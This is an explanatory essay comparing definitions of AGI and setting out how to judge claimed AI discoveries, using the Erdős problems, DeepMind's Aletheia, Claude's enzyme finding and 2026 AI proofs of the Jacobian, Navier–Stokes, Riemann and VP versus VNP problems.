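The table applies each definition to the best single model available in early December 2026. "Untested" means nobody appears to have published the comparison the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | True of language models since about 2023 |
| At least the median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Untested | Good results on short tasks, but no broad comparison with a representative sample |
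| Above the median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties | Untested | No completed profile |
| AGI score of 100 percent (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and later models have no score |
| At least the median skilled adult on most tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Epoch's 11 tasks count against it but cover one workplace |
| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Untested | ARC-AGI-3 covers only closed-ended games |
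| Typical cognitive tasks, with no weak point that expert teams can find (Legg's minimal AGI) | Not met | Kelly and colleagues found weak points in vision |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks (Mollick) | Not met | "Almost", in Mollick's judgment |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | Falls short of Epoch's employee standard and fails at much physical work |
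| Every cognitive capability of the human brain, consistently (Hassabis) | Not met | Uneven perception, and no evidence of learning over months |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Untested | No published attempt at all ten |

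## How to decide whether an AI has produced new research

A test of average ability uses questions that people can already answer. Research has no answer key, so anyone judging a claimed discovery has to ask whether the result is new, whether it is correct, and whether it matters to the field. They also have to ask who chose the problem and supplied the main idea, how many attempts it took, and how much it cost.

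Many of the best-documented claims concern the more than one thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists these problems and marks each as open or solved.

### Whether the result is new

OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and in October 2025 posts on social media credited it with solving them. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the next month, accurately describes the work as locating earlier solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. This was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems already solved, but GPT-5 hadn't proved anything new.

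The word "open" had misled people. On Bloom's site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one. Experts may never have tried to solve the problem.

Specialists have to search the literature to settle whether a result is new, and other people then need time to object. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built by Google DeepMind, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. They found it harder to establish whether a solution was new than to check the proof. They counted nine new solutions at one stage, but only five by the time they published in January. In March they reduced the count to four in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), because someone had found a solution to problem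 935 in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that uses data accessed in September, still gives five.

The earlier solutions were often in odd places. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the problem. Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians rarely duplicate one another's published work in this way. They think AI does so because many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had produced them. They also find it highly plausible that people had already discovered the remaining "new" solutions but never bothered to publish them.

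A model may also have absorbed a solution during training and reproduced it without knowing the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it hadn't copied a published answer, but the logs don't record what a model picked up in training. If the model worked out the answer independently, the rediscovery is good evidence of its ability, even though it adds nothing to the field.

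### Whether it is correct

The best evidence that a result is correct is a formal proof in mathematics, or the same result from another laboratory in an experimental science. Neither shows that the result answers the right question.

Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were worthless because they depended on a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to answer the easiest interpretation. Sometimes the problem itself was badly worded, as with problem 75, which Bloom's site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which took some real mathematics, but not the one Erdős had in mind. Checking such a proof in Lean would not have revealed the mismatch.

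Lean is also of limited help with proofs that build on recent research, because people have formalized only a tiny part of the mathematical literature. Experts have to read these proofs in ordinary, unformalized form and check their references. When Feng and colleagues trained their model to search the web, it mostly stopped inventing papers but still credited real papers with results they don't contain. A reader who recognizes the paper's title but doesn't look up the theorem will miss the error.

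Experts can also disagree about whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released FirstProof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they knew but had not published, and gave AI developers eight days to solve them. Seven experts read Aletheia's solution to the eighth question, and five judged it correct. OpenAI announced six solutions that it called "highly likely" to be right, but mathematicians quickly found a flaw in one.

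### Whether it matters to the field

Feng and colleagues propose a scale of mathematical significance and use it to grade their own results. The table gives their grades as of March 2026.

| Level | Meaning | Aletheia's results |
|---|---|---|
| **0. Negligible novelty** | Suitable as a student exercise or olympiad question | Three Erdős problems |
| **1. Minor novelty** | New, but not enough for a professional research paper | One Erdős problem |
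| **2. Publication grade** | Publishable in a respectable research journal | Five papers |
| **3. Major advance** | Worthy of one of the top five mathematics journals | None |
| **4. Landmark breakthrough** | A once-in-a-generation result | None |

Level 2 is deliberately very wide because it has to cover most of what professional mathematicians publish. Feng and colleagues warn that a level 2 paper doesn't show that AI has matched human mathematicians. In March they knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3, but AI-written proofs made that assessment out of date later in the year.

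Only specialists in the area can assign a level. Peer review is a reasonable substitute for asking them directly, but in mathematics it typically takes more than a year, and the publicity for an AI result is over within a week.

How long an Erdős problem has been open is a poor guide to its importance, because many of these problems were obscure and not difficult. Feng and colleagues say that the right expert could easily have solved any of the ones Aletheia solved.

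A problem's fame can also be a misleading guide to how much its solution matters. An AI helped to refute the famous Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. One safeguard is to rate problems before anyone solves them, as Epoch AI does with a collection of open problems that it grades from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

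### Who chose the problem and had the idea

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy separately from significance, with three levels modeled on the ones for self-driving cars:

- **H, primarily human:** People produced the core mathematics, and the AI did minor work such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs.
- **C, collaboration:** People and the AI both made essential contributions.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** The AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human help.

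A result then gets a letter and a number. Aletheia's best autonomous result, rated A2, is a paper that calculates eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Researchers had worked out some of them but didn't know how to find the rest. Aletheia found a general method using techniques from a part of mathematics that those researchers didn't know well.

To support such a grade, Feng and colleagues publish a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what the people asked and what the AI contributed, along with the full prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three questions and three correct answers. The card for a C2 paper on arrangements of gas molecules shows that Aletheia supplied the overall strategy, while two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some steps. This is the reverse of the division of labor people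 usually expect.

The grades still depend on judgment. Feng and colleagues classify a paper on decision-making algorithms as H2, partly because they think its human authors could have made the AI's contribution themselves. That is doubtful, because several mathematicians had worked on that step and Aletheia's bound was significantly better than theirs. "Primarily human" may still be fair, since the AI's share of the paper was small.

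The scale also doesn't account for who chose the problem. The eigenweights paper gets an A even though people posed every question in it. This is reasonable for measuring problem-solving ability, but Hassabis thinks choosing the right question is the hardest part of science for a machine. An A is therefore not evidence that an AI could run a research program.

A developer that chooses the problem may pick one it already knows its model can solve. An outsider can prevent this by naming the problem first. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field, and Claude completed it a month later. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, he explains that he wanted a problem he knew was hard from having tried something similar. He chose a heavy computation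 over a proof because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Physicists already knew in principle how to do the calculation, so Claude's success is stronger evidence of its skill and persistence than of its originality.

The main idea may also come from someone who had nothing to do with the project. GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in the winter of 2025–26. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce those results, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three of the arguments appear to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. An interaction card would not show that, because nobody typed Pomerance's ideas into the prompt.

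Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much of the work an AI did. Feng and colleagues say mathematicians now do too, since a paper gets far more attention if an AI seems to have done the work. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model on FirstProof but didn't disclose how. Without the prompts, readers can't tell whether those people supplied the key step or only encouragement.

### How many attempts lay behind the success

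People usually report an AI's successes and leave out its failures. Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems is valuable because Feng and colleagues reported both. The table uses the corrected figures from March.

| Stage | Number | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
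| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, including partial solutions | 4 | 0.6% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Aletheia therefore produced one apparently new result for every 175 problems it attempted. Only one of the four, a solution to problem 1051 about whether the sums of certain series are irrational, is rated above level 0 on the significance scale. Counting only that one, the success rate is 1 in 700.

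The same run has a success rate of 31.5 percent if every technically correct answer among the 200 that people graded counts, or 6.5 percent if only the 13 meaningful ones do. Both percentages are accurate, but they leave out the 500 problems for which there was no answer to grade, and nine of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. A success rate for new research should be the number of new results divided by the number of problems attempted.

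A rate of 1 in 175 is not necessarily bad. Aletheia went through 700 open problems in about a week, and no mathematician has seriously attempted that many, so there is no human baseline. The rate is also for one model from November 2025, and the same team had a substantially stronger model by January.

The number of attempts at each problem also matters. DeepMind ran Aletheia twice on FirstProof, with a different underlying model each time. Most experts accepted four solutions from one run and five from the other. DeepMind's headline figure was six because it counted a question as solved if either run succeeded. That is a fair measure of what two runs can find when experts are available to pick out the good answers, but a user who ran the system once would have got four or five correct solutions.

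The best way to show all the attempts is to fix the list of problems in advance and publish every outcome, as FirstProof allowed. The eigenweights paper has no such record. It came from a wider effort to test the model on research problems, and the model made no progress on most of them on its own.

### What it cost

The cost of a discovery includes the failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Suppose that each of Aletheia's attempts cost *a*, each quick check by a mathematician cost *q*, and each careful review by a specialist cost *s*. The team made 700 attempts, had 212 answers to check, and sent 27 of them to specialists. With four new results, the cost of each was

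(700*a* + 212*q* + 27*s*) / 4 = 175*a* + 53*q* + 6.75*s*

With made-up but plausible prices of $10 for an attempt, $50 for a quick check and $2,000 for a careful review, each new result would cost about $18,000. Computing would account for a tenth of that. A press release that counted only the successful attempt would report a cost of $10.

Feng and colleagues make a similar complaint about the claim that AI is "accelerating science". Its supporters tend to cite cases in which an AI did a task faster than a person would have, but leave out the hours people spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors, and searching the literature for work the AI might have copied. A formal proof removes most of the work of checking that a result is correct, but it doesn't help people find out whether the result is new.

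Published costs are often hard to interpret. For FirstProof, DeepMind reported the computing used for each answer only as a multiple of the amount used for problem 1051. The seventh question took about ten times as much computing as anything the team had seen before, but readers can't tell from this how much it cost in dollars.

A cost figure also needs a date, because computing costs fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a result that takes $100,000 of computing today would take about $1,600 in three years. So a high price is a good reason to doubt that an AI can make such discoveries routinely now, but a weak reason to doubt that it will soon. Specialists' time isn't getting cheaper nearly as fast, so checking the results will probably make up a growing share of the total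 cost.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Even a result that passes every check may not be superhuman, because people use that word for at least three different accomplishments.

**A result can be called superhuman because no person had reached it before.** By that standard, every new theorem is superhuman, including those in an ordinary doctoral thesis. Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 also qualifies if nobody had found it before, although experts don't think it would justify a research paper by itself. Calling a result superhuman means more when many capable people have tried hard to get it and failed.

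Showing that an AI reliably beats the best individual researchers requires a comparison over many problems. Research problems are hard to reuse, because any AI with internet access can look up the answer once someone publishes it. FirstProof avoided this by using unpublished answers, but it couldn't compare AI with people because the people who chose the questions had already solved them. A fair contest would give the same unsolved problems to an AI and to the leading specialists in each area, with the same deadline, and count what each side proved.

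**Outdoing a whole field.** To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, an AI would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is about the size of an entire specialized research field. With 20,000 experts, it would put 200,000 years of work into a single problem.

Nobody can run that experiment. Past human effort is sometimes a rough substitute, as when an AI solves a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. But few problems in pure mathematics have ever had thousands of people working on them full time, and the people who did work on them certainly weren't all coordinating with one another. A famous proof would also show only that the AI had beaten people on one problem, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to beat them in nearly every domain.

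They considered an alternative standard, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected this partly because it might be much harder to meet. But it is easier to test on a small scale than the standard based on an imaginary field of experts, because researchers could compare what an AI proves alone with what it proves with specialists' help. Specialists still made a difference in early 2026. After Aletheia solved problem 1051, another DeepMind system suggested a more general theorem without proving it, and mathematicians then extended the theorem further and proved it.

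The milestones of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, come closest to the second meaning. Its *superhuman coder* can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. People could still decide which experiments to run. Its *superhuman AI researcher* can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and in many copies, so it also has to come up with the ideas.

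Both milestones concern a single field. A superhuman coder might not meet the research standard, because it could depend on people for every hypothesis. A superhuman AI researcher would meet it within AI research. A company that ran thousands of copies might outdo the rest of the field through numbers and speed, even if the best human could have had every idea the copies had.

### Claude's enzyme system

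On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. As Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) explains, they found an unusual system built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to it was a series of repeated DNA sequences that resembled CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

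Within days, a biologist disputed that the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he described the system in 2022 and had shared the data with Claude (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*). The Copenhagen work was unpublished. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

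Both sides could be right, because a pattern can be missing from every public database and still be known to one laboratory. If Mestre's records from 2022 contain the same system, Claude's finding was a rediscovery. If Anthropic is also right about the training data, Claude made the rediscovery independently, and it still counts as evidence of what Claude can do. Dated files from Copenhagen could settle whether Mestre had already recorded the system, and an outside audit of Claude's training data and the agents' logs could largely settle whether Claude found it independently.

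The overlap strengthens the case that the result is correct, since two groups seem to have found the same pattern. The result's importance is much less certain, because in early October nobody knew what the system does. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's objection that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. Anthropic points out that CRISPR and other revolutionary tools began when a scientist noticed something odd. That is true, but these examples are all oddities that turned out to matter, so they don't show how many others led nowhere.

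How much people contributed is also in dispute. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that its scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggested. "High-level direction" could mean telling the agents to look for anything unusual, or telling them to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases, which would have given them most of the idea. A full record of the instructions would show which they were told.

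The search narrowed about 200,000 candidates down to a few that seemed worth studying. Sorting through candidates was the task, so the rejected ones weren't failures in the way that Aletheia's wrong proofs were. A success rate would have to count whole searches, including any that found nothing. The search used 950 agents for 21 hours, which is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work if an agent did as much in an hour as a person. Finding out what the system does would take additional laboratory work.

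MIT Technology Review considers the sorting legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. It objects that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two verdicts, breakthrough or bust. On the evidence available by early October, the agents had found, with an unknown amount of human guidance, a real pattern that may deserve further study. If Mestre had found this pattern in 2022, the agents' finding was not superhuman even in the weakest sense, because a person had already made it.

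## What AI has proved in mathematics and theoretical computer science

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no major advance in mathematics that an AI had made on its own. By the end of November, AI systems had answered several of the field's most famous open questions, sometimes with substantial human help.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Open since | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Internal OpenAI model |
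| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | 1939 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | Blow-up of the forced Navier–Stokes equations | 1934 | Internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October and 24 November | Fastest Fourier transform and matrix multiplication | 1960s | OpenAI models |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Claude |
| 23 November | VP versus VNP | 1979 | Claude, and separately an OpenAI model |

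### Unit distances

Given *n* points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, because each point is then exactly one unit from many others. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any positive number ε, however small, the count stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

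In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It proved that, for some fixed positive δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Specialists had worked on this problem for decades, unlike the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved.

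### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about when polynomial maps are invertible. A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is invertible if the output always determines the input.

The map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant is not zero there, two different inputs close to that point can't give the same output. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must be invertible everywhere. This is easy to prove in one dimension, since a polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line.

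On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had a counterexample from Claude Fable 5. In the announcement, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with the work that led to the counterexample, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post.

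The whole counterexample fits in three lines. With *u* as shorthand for 1 + *xy*, the map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

*P* = *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1)

*Q* = *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can show with fractions that this map is not invertible, because three different inputs give the same output.

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *u* | *P* | *Q* | *R* |
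|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The other half of the check is the determinant. It comes from a three-by-three table of how fast *P*, *Q* and *R* change as *x*, *y* and *z* change. At any point where *x* = 0, the rows of the table are

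*P*: 3*yz* + 7*y*³, 8*y*, 1

*Q*: 3*z* + 12*y*², 1, 0

*R*: 2, 0, 0

The determinant of this table is −2, whatever *y* and *z* are. When *x* is not zero, the determinant has many more terms, but they cancel and leave −2 again. A computer algebra program can confirm this almost instantly. Ramos and colleagues also checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant independent of Lean.

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search would probably have failed. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299 conditions, apparently a slip for 1,329.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, far fewer than the number of conditions.

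The example looks less surprising in terms of multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three could have been *L*, with the other two making up *Q*, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the multiplication can't be undone.

Multiplication can be undone locally, however, if *L* and *Q* have no root in common. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so someone who knew which root belonged to *L* before the change can still identify it afterward. Multiplication therefore has both properties that a counterexample needs. But the pairs (*L*, *Q*) also have to form an ordinary three-dimensional space, and each pair has five coefficients. Two equations reduce the five dimensions to three. One fixes a quantity that measures whether *L* and *Q*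 share a root, and the other fixes a single coefficient of the cubic. Most surfaces defined this way cannot be flattened into ordinary space by a polynomial change of variables, but this one can. Tao can verify that by calculation, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

He posted all this the day after the announcement, and disclosed that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm some calculations.

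### Navier–Stokes with a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity **u**, pressure *p*, viscosity ν and an outside force **f**, they state that

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

and that the fluid doesn't compress. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

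The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unbounded space and in periodically repeating space respectively. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down in those same settings when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. That meets the terms of the official problem, but A and C could both be true, so the proof doesn't settle whether a viscous fluid can break down without an outside force.

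The problem allows a force **f**, but keeping that force smooth is hard. If a mathematician invents a motion that reaches infinite speed, puts it into the equation and solves for **f**, then **f** will normally become infinite or jagged too. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms must all grow without limit while canceling so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a solution in which the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The fast-moving region shrinks quickly enough to keep the total energy finite. The construction works for every positive viscosity.

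Much of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had built singular flows by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had used this method to make a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, blow up. Each layer had a smooth force, but the combined force was messy, and the missing step was to keep it smooth.

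OpenAI's staff set the goal and did some of the management. After hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, they assigned groups of AI agents to all the open Millennium problems. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others that they break down. Nearly 100 agents then found a blow-up for the Euler equations without any force, in about 50 hours. The staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

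The rumor concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several AI models to prove blow-up for the forced Euler equations. They announced their proof 12 hours before OpenAI's release. OpenAI acknowledges their priority on that result and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The rumor was also useful because it suggested which problems might be within reach.

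### The October release and the speed of algorithms

On 6 October OpenAI published 377 mathematical results at once. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett describes how he downloaded the accompanying formal proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

One of the results concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. For a signal of *n* numbers, the obvious method takes about *n*² steps, and the fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n*. OpenAI's algorithm replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power very slightly below 1. For a billion numbers, the improvement is less than one part in a billion. OpenAI also found a way to multiply large integers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, which many experts had thought was impossible.

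Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he argues that judging the results by direct use misses the point, because people who understood the underlying ideas could do new things with them, including some practical things.

The Fourier result led to a bigger one on 24 November, when OpenAI proved that linear circuits need about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations and can't use fewer. Linear circuits are the standard model of such calculations, and each operation in them only scales and adds numbers. For a billion numbers, √log *n* is between 5 and 6 while log *n* is about 30, though constant factors could cancel the saving.

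On the same day, OpenAI answered a similar question about multiplying two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for matrices with *n* rows and columns. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and other researchers lowered it further. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that no algorithm can do better. For matrices with a million rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps from 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10¹³, ignoring constant factors.

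Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he was most surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2. Someone can show that a fast algorithm exists by producing one, but to show that none exists, they have to rule out every possible algorithm, including ones based on ideas nobody has had.

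### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. According to the hypothesis, all of these zeros except a well-understood "trivial" set lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. This gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Mathematicians had already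 proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirmed all their conclusions at once (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line. This means the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than roughly x^(7/8). Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. The proof relied partly on techniques that he and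 Alexander Dunn had pioneered.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalized version that covers a larger family of functions. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He set the direction, adapting an older proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

There was no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. No one could have read it all, but volunteers verified it in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

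1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The logic is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

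The target statement was publicly recorded in a library that other mathematicians maintain, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to make it easier to prove.

Five days later Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checking programs accepted it.

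### VP versus VNP

A two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) has determinant *ad* − *bc* and *permanent* *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, the determinant likewise adds half of the products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each has more than two quintillion products when written out in full.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they let a computer skip most of the work. It takes about *n*³ steps for a matrix with *n* rows, or 8,000 for 20 rows. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps, which is roughly a million for 20 rows and doubles with each added row. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*. This is the claim that VP and VNP, two classes of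 algebraic problems, are different. Researchers considered it an easier problem to try before P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds. For some positive constant *c* in each case, the number of steps is at least

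*n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)) for Anthropic and *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/4)) for OpenAI.

The exponent grows without limit in both proofs, so the amount of computation required eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. But the exponent grows very slowly. If *c* were 1, Anthropic's exponent would not reach 10 until *n* had 435 digits. The true amount of computation may be close to 2ⁿ, which neither proof confirms or rules out. Neither proof covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding is the same as subtracting and the permanent therefore equals the determinant.

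Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean. Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, acknowledges that only AI readers judged whether the formal statements match the informal ones, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). People can check that match quickly, since they need to read only the definitions and the final statement.

Among other AI results in complexity theory, Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

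### What people had expected

In August, when Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed, Scientific American described the problem as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. He had thought that proving a lower bound above 2 on the exponent of matrix multiplication might be nearly as hard as P versus NP.

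AI researchers surveyed in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", which meant machines that could do every task, including proving theorems. A forecaster who gave that date could not consistently have given a later one for research mathematics. The proofs of 2026 came 21 years before 2047. They don't show that the forecast was wrong, because a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be bad at physical tasks.

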